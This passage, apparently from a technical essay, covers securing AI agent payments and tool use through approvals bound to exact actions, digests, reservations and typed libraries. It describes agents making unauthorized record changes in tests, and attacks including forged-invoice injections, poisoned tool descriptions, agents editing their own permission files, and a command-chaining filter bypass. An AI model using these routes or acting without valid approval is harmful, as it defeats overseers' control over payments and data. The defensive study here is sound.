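If the form omits a field, the agent can change that field after the approval without the gate detecting it. The form in *SecureClaw* therefore covers the arguments, the caller, the session and the versions of the records involved. The manifest in Santos-Grueiro's CXI serves the same purpose.

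The form also needs the result of any lookup. A company can stop the simplest invoice fraud by having `pay_invoice` take the account from the registry instead of from the call. But the supervisor would then approve only "invoice 9304, $4,200", and an attacker who changed the registry an hour later would receive the money even though the call matched the approval exactly. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* describes this failure as stale consent. Its remedy is to work out the effect of a risky call in a dry run and ask the person to approve that effect.

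### What the approver sees

The supervisor should read the canonical form, or a page that trusted code produces from it, because a hijacked agent could describe a payment to a thief as "the usual monthly payment".

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) describes a property called consent integrity. Trusted code outside the agent must show the person the real action, including its security-relevant effects, through a channel that the agent cannot write to or answer. No other action may run under the resulting approval. Weng adapted the idea from digital signatures and from hardware cryptocurrency wallets, which show the transaction on a small trusted screen because malicious software may control the computer's own screen.

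Kodathala and colleagues tested the effect of the display using 15 current language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown a card generated from the call by trusted code instead. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The experiment included no people, so it shows only that the card contained the information needed to spot the attacks.

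### A digest of the approved form

The gate now needs a record of what the supervisor approved. It can calculate a **digest**, a short value that a mathematical function derives from the whole text:

$$h = \text{SHA-256}(\text{canonical form})$$

SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a 256-bit digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest. The gate stores the digest $h$ with the approval. Just before paying, it puts the call into canonical form again and recalculates the digest. If the agent has replaced 7720-4416 with 5550-1893, the digests differ and the gate refuses the payment.

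However, a digest is not secret. An agent can calculate the correct digest for a payment to the thief, so it must not be able to create or edit the approval record. SecureClaw's gateway calculates the digest with a secret key that the agent does not have. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that sends the digest to the approver's phone, which signs it with a passkey, a cryptographic key that the phone can use without revealing it. Their gateway then runs its own stored copy of the call, so the agent can no longer alter it.

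An auditor can also verify the signature later without trusting the company's software. But the signature proves only that the supervisor's phone signed the digest. The phone does not display the payment, so whether the supervisor saw 7720-4416 depends on the page that showed it. In the researchers' tests, a separate phone gave no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the agent's own computer. The phone would matter more if an attacker controlled that computer.

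### Using an approval once

A digest alone doesn't stop the agent from reusing an approval. `pay_invoice` would reject a second payment of the full $4,200. But if the supervisor approved a first instalment of $2,100, an identical second call would pass every check in the tool, and its digest would match the approval.

The gate therefore gives each approval a unique number and an expiry time, and marks the number as used when it pays. It has to check and mark the number in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two copies of the call arrived together, the gate could accept the same approval for both. The expiry time stops the agent from using a March approval in June.

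If the bank's reply gets lost after that, nobody should approve a second attempt until the company has used the idempotency key to find out whether the bank paid.

### Changes between the approval and the payment

The approval in the example includes version 7 of the vendor's record. If somebody edits the record, it becomes version 8, and the gate blocks the payment until the supervisor reviews it again. This prevents an attacker from getting a payment approved and then changing the facts that made it acceptable.

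The company has to choose carefully which record versions each approval names. If each approval named a version of the entire ledger, every payment would change the ledger and cancel all the other pending approvals. Santos-Grueiro measured an extreme case in which 16 programs tried to change the same record at once. Only one change succeeded each time, because it made the other approvals out of date. For an invoice, the versions of that invoice and the vendor's record are probably enough.

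A gate that checks the approval, spends a second preparing the payment and then sends it will miss anything that happens during that second. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The gate can prevent it by checking again within the same indivisible operation that sends the payment.

Tying an approval to the action that runs is harder when one system stores approvals and another stores the records. Santos-Grueiro tested five arrangements in which somebody withdrew an approval just after a successful check. The change still went through with no guard, with a check of the record's version, and with two kinds of repeated check that were separate from the write. Only the arrangement that required a reservation, a single-use permission for one exact change, blocked it. The approval service issues the reservation, and the service that stores the records uses it up in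 the same step as the write. In the test, the approval service did not issue a reservation because the approval was no longer in force.

A reservation leaves a short gap of its own, because withdrawing the original approval does not cancel it. Suppose the reservation lasts for a time $\tau$ and each system's clock is within $\epsilon$ of the true time. The issuing clock may run fast by $\epsilon$, which makes the expiry too late, and the receiving clock may run slow by $\epsilon$. The change can therefore happen as late as

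$$\tau + 2\epsilon$$

after the approval service issued the reservation. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, a supervisor who changes their mind has at most 1.002 seconds to wait before the old permission is useless.

Telling the agent about a change helps, but it can't replace the final check, because an approval can lapse after the model has finished its output. Santos-Grueiro ran five models on tasks whose instructions allowed a change to the records only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. In the 36 runs per model where something changed without notice, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorized change to the records and completed the task 25 times, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so 30 times. When the software notified them, these counts fell to one and zero, respectively. Two older or smaller models still made such changes more often, even when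 notified.

### Evidence from two different approvals

A gate that checks each fact separately can accept a payment nobody has authorized. Suppose the supervisor gives approval A while the vendor's record is at version 7. The record changes to version 8, and the supervisor gives approval B for the new version but then withdraws it. The gate checks that some approval matches the current version, which B does, and that some approval has not been withdrawn, which is true of A. It then accepts the payment, even though A is out of date and B has been withdrawn.

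If the gate checks separately whether any approval is still in force and whether any approval names version 8, A satisfies the first check and B the second. Both checks pass even though the supervisor has no approval in force for a payment under version 8.

Santos-Grueiro's proposal, commit-time authorization, requires all the evidence to belong to the same approval. At the moment of the change, that approval must still be in force and cover this exact action. The facts it depended on must be current, any earlier steps must be complete, and the action's task must not have been cancelled. He proved in Lean that a system following these rules never makes a change without one complete approval. The proof assumes that every change passes through the final check, that the services supplying the evidence are honest, and that the policy lists every relevant fact.

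### Four designs compared

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes the remaining design, built for agents that mix private and untrusted information. When a rule blocks a call, the agent can request a ruling from an outside authority, which may be a person, a program or another model. The company sets in advance what each authority may approve. A ruling applies to one exact call, and the system uses it up as it sends that call. The ruling does not raise the agent's level of trust, so the next payment needs its own ruling.

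| Design | What an approval covers | What the company has to trust | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weng's consent integrity | One exact action, identified by a digest | The code that intercepts and displays actions, and the channel to the approver | 0.056 ms to analyse a command, excluding interception and display |
| *SecureClaw* | One complete request, including caller and session | The gateway, data store, policy engine and executor | About 15 ms for a policy check, or 149 ms when two separate evaluators share it |
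| Kravchenko and colleagues' APPA | One exact call | The monitor, the descriptions of the tools, the authorities and the code that cleans or relabels data | 88% to 90% of office tasks completed, against 90% to 92.5% without protection |
| Santos-Grueiro's commit-time authorization | One exact change and the facts behind it | The final check, the policy and the services that supply evidence | Less than 1 ms added to an operation of 47 to 57 ms |

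These delays measure different things. The figure for commit-time authorization is relative to a simpler program that already enforced the same policy, so it doesn't show how much delay the protection would add to an unguarded system. Weng's figure leaves out the parts that would take most of the time, because the prototype doesn't include them. A person's reading time would exceed all of these delays.

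*SecureClaw* includes the test closest to the invoice example. An attacker tried to raise an approved payment from $100 to $10,000, redirect another, forge an approval and reuse an old one. The executor, the only component that could make payments, blocked all four attempts and allowed the legitimate payment. With the check switched off, all four attempts succeeded. In a larger test, the executor blocked all 25 attacks and allowed all four legitimate requests.

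On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of cases without protection and in 0.64% (four of 629) with SecureClaw. The policy had permitted the actions in all four, three of which involved the wrong person or lacked information about the context. The actions ran exactly as approved, but the policy should not have approved them. Agents completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks with SecureClaw, compared with 70.1% without it. These runs used GPT-4o mini, an old model, and software clicked "confirm" where a person would have decided.

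Kravchenko and colleagues observed no successful attacks in 1,320 runs protected by APPA. The office tasks included recording a bank transfer only after outside approval, and sending an announcement that policy allowed the agent to send only once. The researchers designed these tasks to exercise APPA's features, so APPA may do less well on other tasks. Task completion with GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 88% to 35% when APPA's refusals no longer included instructions for obtaining a missing permission.

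Santos-Grueiro tested adding a commit-time authorization check to LangChain, a common framework for building agents. In one set of runs, relevant facts changed while a call was waiting for approval. Without the check, LangChain carried out all 28 changes, while the check refused all 28. In another case, each of the five models requested two changes to the same record together, and both received approval when the record was at version 7. The first change created version 8, which invalidated the approval for the second. LangChain made the second change anyway, while the check refused it. A company that approves invoices in batches would encounter this often if several payments depended on the same record.

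Weng tested only three attempts to replace an action after its approval, and the prototype refused all three. Weng fairly describes this small test as a demonstration that the digest works. The prototype also relies on the agent being unable to act without going through it.

### Permission signed in advance

A clerk going on holiday may want the agent to pay invoices that have not arrived yet. Nobody can approve those exact payments in advance, so the clerk has to sign a broader permission. Payment protocols for agents, such as Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), represent permissions as signed **mandates**. Kodathala and colleagues list AP2 among several existing designs that collect an approval through a separate channel and tie it to the details of an action.

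European payment rules already require something similar for people. When a customer authorizes a remote payment, the authentication code must be tied to a specific amount and payee, and the customer must see both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. This works well for a bank transfer because the amount and payee are most of what matters.

An agent's call can contain important fields besides the amount and payee, such as a payment reference that leaks a competitor's prices. A digest of the whole call would prevent later changes to the reference, but a supervisor who saw only the amount and payee would have unknowingly approved the leak.

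For permissions that cover several actions, Kodathala and colleagues propose that every field must match what the user signed unless the permission explicitly leaves it open and sets a limit. It must also state how many times the agent may use it and when it expires. For the absent clerk, a mandate could look like this:

| Part of the payment | What the clerk signs | What the agent may choose |
|---|---|---|
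| Vendor and account | V-2041 and 7720-4416 | Nothing |
| Invoice | Any unpaid invoice from that vendor | Which invoice to pay |
| Amount | At most $5,000 per payment | Any amount up to the limit |
| Number and timing | Two payments by March 31 | The days on which to pay |

The agent can spend at most $10,000 under this mandate, and all of it goes to the real vendor. A forged email with a new account number can't redirect the money because the mandate fixes the account. But the clerk has left the choice of invoice open, so the vendor could still use a hidden sentence to get the agent to pay for broken goods. The clerk could exclude disputed invoices, but only those already in dispute when the mandate is signed. A broader mandate saves more work but leaves more decisions that an attacker can influence.

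### What an exact approval cannot settle

An approver may not understand an accurate description. A supervisor who sees account 5550-1893 may not remember that the vendor uses a different one, and a clerk who approves a technical command may not know what it does. Weng compares consent integrity to a hardware wallet, which guarantees that the display is accurate but not that the owner understands it. Approvers also get tired. When Kodathala and colleagues simulated a person receiving a flood of requests, 45% to 60% of the attacks succeeded even with limits on how many requests the agent could send.

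A command can match its approval exactly and still do something different from what was approved. For example, the contents of a file called `month_end` may change after the command to run it is approved. The gate can include a digest of the file in the approval to detect such a change. But the file may start other programs or download instructions from elsewhere, and these can change without affecting the file's digest.

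Weng's prototype tries to work out a command's effects and labels the command uninspectable when it cannot. It raised a warning for 90% of 1,330 known ways of misusing ordinary programs. The 10% it missed all used programs on its trusted list. On 28,798 examples of normal use, it labelled 87% of the commands uninspectable, mostly because the program was not on the list. A longer list would interrupt people less often but let more misuse through. A narrow tool such as `pay_invoice` is much easier to approve, because an examiner has already established what it can change.

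Someone who approves each action separately can also miss what several actions do together. Suppose the clerk has told the agent never to send one vendor's prices to another. The agent asks to copy a vendor's price list into a shared folder, and the clerk agrees. The next day it asks to give a competing vendor access to the folder, and the clerk agrees again. Both descriptions were accurate and both actions ran as approved, but together they did what the clerk had forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes keeping a ledger of earlier actions and the data they used, so that the approval screen can show the combined effect. The clerk would then see that granting access to the folder will show the vendor a competitor's prices.

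## Who may write, certify and change the tools?

An approval tied to one exact payment is only useful if `pay_invoice` is still the program that the examiner certified. Someone who can rewrite the tool, or add another to the list that the gate will run, doesn't need to forge an approval. Clark and Wilson's most basic separation-of-duty rule therefore bars anyone permitted to create or certify a transaction from executing it, at least on production data. Under this rule, a programmer who writes a payment program that skips the balance check for invoice numbers ending in 99 cannot submit such an invoice, and the clerk who can submit one doesn't know about the flaw. The programmer may still test the program on a copy of the ledger.

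Rule E4 applies the same idea to the permission lists. Suppose the controller certifies `pay_invoice`, but the clerk can edit the list that rule E2 requires. The clerk adds `adjust_ledger`, a program that nobody has examined, and the gate runs it, because the list is the gate's only evidence that a program was certified. Editing the list has the same effect as certifying a program, so E4 gives both powers to the same person. It also bars that person from running the program, since a controller who could run it might certify a faulty program and then exploit it.

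### Scripts, skills, tool servers and drafted policies

A coding agent routinely breaks the basic rule. If a clerk asks it to correct 300 misfiled expenses, it writes a short script and runs it on the ledger a few seconds later, though nobody has certified it. If the clerk reads the script first, the clerk is both the certifier and the person for whom it runs. To follow the rule, the agent would run the script only on a copy of the ledger. Somebody else would then review it before another person ran it on the real ledger.

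A list of permitted commands is a poor substitute for certified tools, because an agent allowed to run Python can run any program written in Python. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives the example of a one-line Python command that reads a file the agent's rules forbid it to read. The software that enforces the rules can check that the command is permitted, but not what the program inside it will do.

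An agent that edits its own configuration violates E4 more directly. Suppose the list of actions that need no approval is a file on the clerk's disk. If the agent can write to that file, it can add `pay_invoice` and then pay without asking. The agent has then acted as certifier, and every payment in the log will comply with the list. The company can prevent this with ordinary file permissions, by running the agent under an account that can read the file but not change it.

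Agents can also install skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, for a new kind of task. When an agent installs a stranger's skill on its own initiative, the agent is the only certifier. When the clerk chooses the skill, the clerk certifies it. Both cases break the rule, because the certifier also uses the skill. Scripts are programs, so any script that can change the ledger needs an examiner. The instructions are only text for the model, so the gate should give them no more authority over protected arguments than it gives a stranger's email.

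Some tools run on another company's computers. The agent connects to a server, often through the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024, and receives each tool's definition, including a description for the model to read. Suppose the controller reviews `check_vendor`, which looks up whether a vendor is a registered business. A month later, the server's owner adds an instruction to the description so that the model will include the vendor's bank details in every request. The tool's name is unchanged, so a gate that lists tools by name still allows it. The owner has in effect certified a new tool without authority, which breaks E4.

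The gate can catch this change by storing a digest of the definition that the controller approved and refusing any definition that doesn't match it. However, the server's owner can also change the program behind the definition, which the digest doesn't cover and the company can't inspect. The company should therefore treat the server's answers as UDIs and give the server no access to the ledger.

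A language model can also draft the gate's rules, as one did for Sankar and colleagues' customer-service experiments. People corrected those drafts, so they remained the certifiers, but they also had to notice missing rules, which is harder than correcting written ones. Two defences that Zhou and colleagues mention, Conseca and IsolateGPT, use a separate language model to write the policy limiting what an agent may do. If nobody reviews such a policy before the gate enforces it, the model that wrote it is the certifier.

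Having a model write the policy may break the rule, depending on how separate that model is from the agent. A model that writes the policy and then proposes payments under it is both creator and user. Giving the two jobs to different models formally satisfies the rule, but an email that misleads both could lead one to loosen the policy and the other to propose the payment. The company can reduce that risk by having the first model write the policy from the clerk's request alone. A person would still have to approve the policy for it to be certified in the sense Clark and Wilson intended.

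### Programs that a type checker must accept

Zhou and colleagues' design lets an agent write and run programs that no person reads. People certify a small library of operations once, and a type checker accepts or rejects each program the agent writes using those operations.

A type specifies what kind of value an expression has, such as a whole number or a date. The agent's program is written in Haskell, where a type also specifies which effects a program may have, such as writing to a file. The developer states the type that the program must have. If that type is a whole number with no effects, the program can do any calculation that produces a whole number, but it cannot access files. If a user asks the agent to calculate a factorial and delete every file on the server, the type checker rejects any program that includes the deletion.

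The ELBA software gives the model the request, the library and the required type, and the model writes a program. Nothing runs until the checker accepts the program. If the checker rejects it, ELBA returns the error message and the model tries again. In tests on AgentDojo, the agents needed about one retry per eight runs and ran out of attempts in 7 of 2,688 runs.

Zhou and colleagues give the example of an agent that compiles bibliographies in which every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science publications. If a developer gave the agent a general code interpreter, it could sort and filter what it finds, but it could also invent an entry and save it with the language's ordinary file-writing function. If the developer instead provided one fixed tool that fetches and saves an entry in one step, the agent could not save an invented entry. It also could not run code on the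 results, so the model would have to read the entries one by one to find the oldest paper.

ELBA's library has separate operations to search DBLP, fetch an entry and append an entry to the file. Fetching produces a value of type `Trusted Bib`, the only type the append operation accepts. The library hides the function that makes such a value from plain text, so the agent's program can obtain one only by fetching it. The program may sort, filter and compare entries, but it cannot save an entry it wrote itself. It cannot use the ordinary file-writing function either, because that function has an effect that the type required of the program does not allow.

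Zhou and colleagues had the agent compile bibliographies on 100 topics, using Claude Sonnet 5. None of its 925 citations had the wrong authors, year or identifier. The design rules out such errors as long as DBLP's records are right. An ordinary agent with a web search tool got 19 of 1,002 citations wrong and used about 65 times as much input text. The fixed tool would also have prevented invented citations, but the researchers did not include it in the comparison. The types cannot ensure that a paper is relevant to the topic.

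This agent can write and run programs without breaking the basic rule, because its programs are not transactions in Clark and Wilson's sense. Only the library's operations can change the file. The agent's program chooses which operations to run and in what order, as a clerk does at a keyboard. The people who certify the library must establish that the fetch operation reads from DBLP and that nothing else can produce a `Trusted Bib`.

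### Typed programs for paying invoices

The company could write a similar library for payments:

```
lookupAccount :: VendorId -> PayIO (Registered Account)
payInvoice    :: InvoiceId -> Registered Account -> Amount -> PayIO ()
```

Each line gives an operation's name, the values it takes and, after the last arrow, what it produces. `PayIO` marks a program that can affect the world only through this library. The checker would accept a program written by the agent that pays this week's invoices from smallest to largest. It would reject one that takes account 5550-1893 from the forged email, because a piece of text is not a `Registered Account`.

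If an examiner has certified `payInvoice`, every payment keeps the ledger valid. The induction for tool calls then covers any program the agent could write with the library, however long. If the program fails halfway, some invoices remain unpaid, but the ledger is still valid. (ELBA does not retry automatically after such a failure, so it would not repeat the payments that had already gone through.)

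These types still allow a payment for one vendor's invoice to go to another vendor's registered account, and they do not establish whether the clerk wanted the payment. A type checker enforces only the rules that the library's author managed to express in the types.

An agent's program can call the model again as a helper to write another program, but the type checker prevents the agent from extending its permissions this way. The helper's program must have the type required at that point in the parent program, which may be stricter than the parent's type but never looser. A bibliography agent can't get a program with unrestricted file access from a helper, for the same reason that it can't write one itself. In this respect the language enforces E4 on the agent.

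Zhou and colleagues prove a general version of this claim. Let $e$ be a program, $t$ a type and $P$ some property of the tool calls a program can make, such as "it saves only entries from DBLP". Suppose the language guarantees, for ordinary programs, that

$$e \text{ has type } t \implies P(\text{tool calls of } e)$$

The theorem extends the same guarantee to programs that call a language model. The proof replaces each call with an ordinary function that asks the model for a program, checks it, and either runs it or returns nothing. The new program makes the same tool calls as the old one and contains only ordinary code, so the language's guarantee applies to it. Generated programs may call the model again, so the proof uses induction on how deeply these calls can nest.

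Like the induction for certified tools, the theorem holds whatever the model outputs. It assumes, however, that programs can't hide their effects from the checker. Standard Haskell has a few functions that allow this, so ELBA's guarantee requires a restricted version of the language that excludes them.

Strict types also block useful work. In AgentDojo's simulated office chat, Zhou and colleagues tested a policy under which an agent loses privileges when it reads untrusted text. The models resisted every ordinary attack even without the policy, so the researchers simulated the worst case. Whenever an agent received text containing an attack, they replaced its whole prompt with that text. Each model faced 735 such attacks.

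| Model | Attacks resisted without the policy | Attacks resisted with it | Tasks completed without the policy | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8% | 100% | 71.2% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6% | 100% | 75.8% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.5% | 100% | 75.9% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5% | 100% | 67.2% | 40.0% |

When there was no attack, agents completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks with the policy and 14 to 18 without it. CaMeL, under its own policy, completed 4 to 6. Much of the loss comes from tasks that require the agent to use information from an untrusted source for a privileged action, which the policy does not allow.

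### When generated code may upgrade data

Some tasks require an agent's program to turn untrusted data into trusted data. In Clark and Wilson's model, this upgrades an unconstrained data item to a constrained data item, and only a certified transformation procedure (TP) may do it. An agent that writes its own code for the upgrade is therefore writing a TP, which must be certified before it may perform the upgrade.

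Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, study when this is safe. They designed LLMbda, a very small programming language for agents, and proved theorems about it in Lean. Every value in LLMbda carries a label, which can mark it as untrusted. The `endorse` operation removes that mark so that a program can, for example, use a value from a file in a payment.

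An attacker would like the agent to generate code that endorses the attacker's account number. LLMbda's main protection is that generated code runs with the label of the conversation that produced it. If $c$ is the label of the running code and $g$ the label that the code asks for, the result of an endorsement has the label

$$c \sqcup g$$

where $\sqcup$ picks the less trusted of the two. Suppose the model reads the forged email and then writes code that endorses account 5550-1893. The conversation contains untrusted text, so $c$ is untrusted, and the account number remains untrusted however often the code endorses it. If the model writes the code before it reads any email, $c$ is trusted and the endorsement works.

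This protection fails if an earlier step has already endorsed the attacker's text. Suppose the agent's program summarizes the email, endorses the summary and then asks the model to write code based on it. The conversation now looks trusted, so the new code can endorse any value. Garby and colleagues call this a cascade and prevent it with a restricted operation, `robust_endorse`, which permanently marks every value it endorses and stops the program if a value already has the mark. The mark also spreads to code that the model writes from an endorsed summary, and to the values handled by that code, so a second endorsement fails. The interpreter rejects generated code that contains the unrestricted `endorse`.

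Another restricted form, `bounded_endorse`, upgrades a value only if it is on a fixed list. If the list has $n$ values, an attacker who controls the input can convey at most $\log_2 n$ bits through one upgrade. For a model that sorts each expense into one of eight categories, the limit is three bits. The attacker may cause a payment for chairs to be filed under travel, but cannot insert text of their own.

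`bounded_endorse` first endorses a copy of the value, then compares the copy with the list and releases it only if it matches. This order is easy to get wrong. If the program checked the original value before endorsing it, the choice to endorse would depend on an untrusted value. That would make the code that follows untrusted too, so the endorsement would have no effect.

With either restriction, people write and certify the upgrade, and the agent's code can only call it, which restores the division of labour Clark and Wilson wanted. However, Garby and colleagues have neither stated formally what the two operations guarantee nor measured them on a benchmark.

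Randori is an agent that may write unrestricted endorsements. It first tries out its program on made-up data, as Clark and Wilson's exception allows a programmer to do, and then runs the finished program on the simulated bank account. The model writes every endorsement before it sees any real outside data. In tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In 873 of those runs, the agent's program did not need the kind of call the attacker wanted, so the more informative figure is 2 of the other 423.

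In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced its contents. The program endorsed what it read and paid the attacker. `robust_endorse` would not have helped, because the program upgraded the value only once, and `bounded_endorse` would have blocked genuine account numbers as well. Garby and colleagues argue that trust in the file comes from the user's decision to delegate to it, and that the endorsement only records that decision. For the forged invoice, this would mean that a clerk who writes "pay what the invoice says" has accepted the risk.

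Without endorsement, the attack failed, but the agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks. The number fell from 36 to 30 of 48 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another. The size of the loss is uncertain because the margins of error are about 20 percentage points or more, but three of the 16 kinds of task require the agent to act on a file and cannot succeed without endorsement.

In Randori, the model that plans the task also certifies the upgrades, which breaks the basic rule. Planning before reading protects the model from the attacker's text but not from its own bad judgement, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops an over-permissive planner from endorsing freely. A careless planner can therefore damage the integrity of the data, but Garby and colleagues proved that endorsements cannot leak secrets, apart from what an observer could learn from whether the program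 finishes.

### Authors who may not publish their own work

Companies can also enforce the separation through the system that stores an agent's instructions and reference documents. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a document store in which agents can read only published documents, which can include prompts, tool documentation and company policies. When a collection of documents is in governed mode, every new document starts as a draft, and a reviewer other than its author must publish it. The programming interface that changes a document's status enforces this rule, so nobody can avoid it by using different software.

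If an agent writes a skill and saves it there, the agent is the author and another account has to publish it. As with Nash and Poland's invoices, the system compares names, so a second account running the same model would pass. The list of reviewers is also a file in the vault. Anyone who could edit it alone could appoint an accomplice, so the company has to protect it as E4 requires.

Governed mode is off by default, and unless it is turned on, a vault publishes every new document automatically. Sulpovar and colleagues consider this suitable for prototypes and for people who work alone, but a company that keeps the default gets no separation of duty. Even governed mode does not protect against a reviewer who approves false content or an impostor who uses a reviewer's account. The paper's two experiments measured whether agents received out-of-date documents and whether repeated searches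 returned the same results, but neither tested the publishing rule.

A company can also protect its policy with a signature. The controller signs the list of tools, their definitions and the gate's rules with a key that the agent cannot use, and the gate checks the signature whenever it loads them. An agent that gains access to the policy file could damage it and stop all payments, but it could not write a different policy that the gate would accept. It might restore an older signed version with looser limits, so the gate should also refuse any version older than the last one it loaded.

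Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, divides authority over actions among several layers of software. One layer proposes an action, another decides whether policy permits it, another issues the authorization, and an enforcement point verifies the authorization before anything runs. Goujon argues informally that only the deciding layer can by itself widen the range of permitted actions, as long as nobody has tampered with the components that supply its information. The guarantee that every action carries a verified authorization also assumes that the keys are safe and that an enforcement point covers every route to an action. The model is conceptual and Goujon reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how often those assumptions would hold in a real company.

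### The cost of certifying every change

Clark and Wilson warned that certification is complex and error-prone, and that it has to be repeated after every change to a program. In a 1980s accounts department, a payment program might have stayed the same for years. If a company's agent has 40 tools and each changes once a month, the controller has to certify about two tools every working day. A controller that busy is likely to start approving changes without reading them, as clerks do with frequent payment requests.

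Software updates can also weaken the code that enforces the lists. Zhou and colleagues cite a fault in the coding agent Claude Code, reported in March 2026. When the agent joined several shell commands into one line, the software compared only the first with the list of forbidden commands, so the rest could bypass it. An examiner who reviewed only the unchanged list would have found nothing wrong. The enforcement code, like the tools, must therefore be examined again after each update.

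ELBA saves the most work where programs change fastest. An agent may write hundreds of programs a day, and the checker examines each one automatically. People have to review the library again only when it changes. They must then review more than the changed lines, because a new operation that turns text into a `Registered Account` would undo the protection without altering `payInvoice`.

The check by Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues can help when a list of permissions changes, but a person still has to decide whether a new permission is safe.

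The company can also reduce the number of tools that need certification. A tool that formats reports may change every week, but if it runs under a read-only account, it cannot corrupt the ledger and new versions need no certificate under C2. The controller can then concentrate on `pay_invoice`, the vendor registry editor and the few other tools that write to CDIs. Those are also the tools the company has the least reason to change often.
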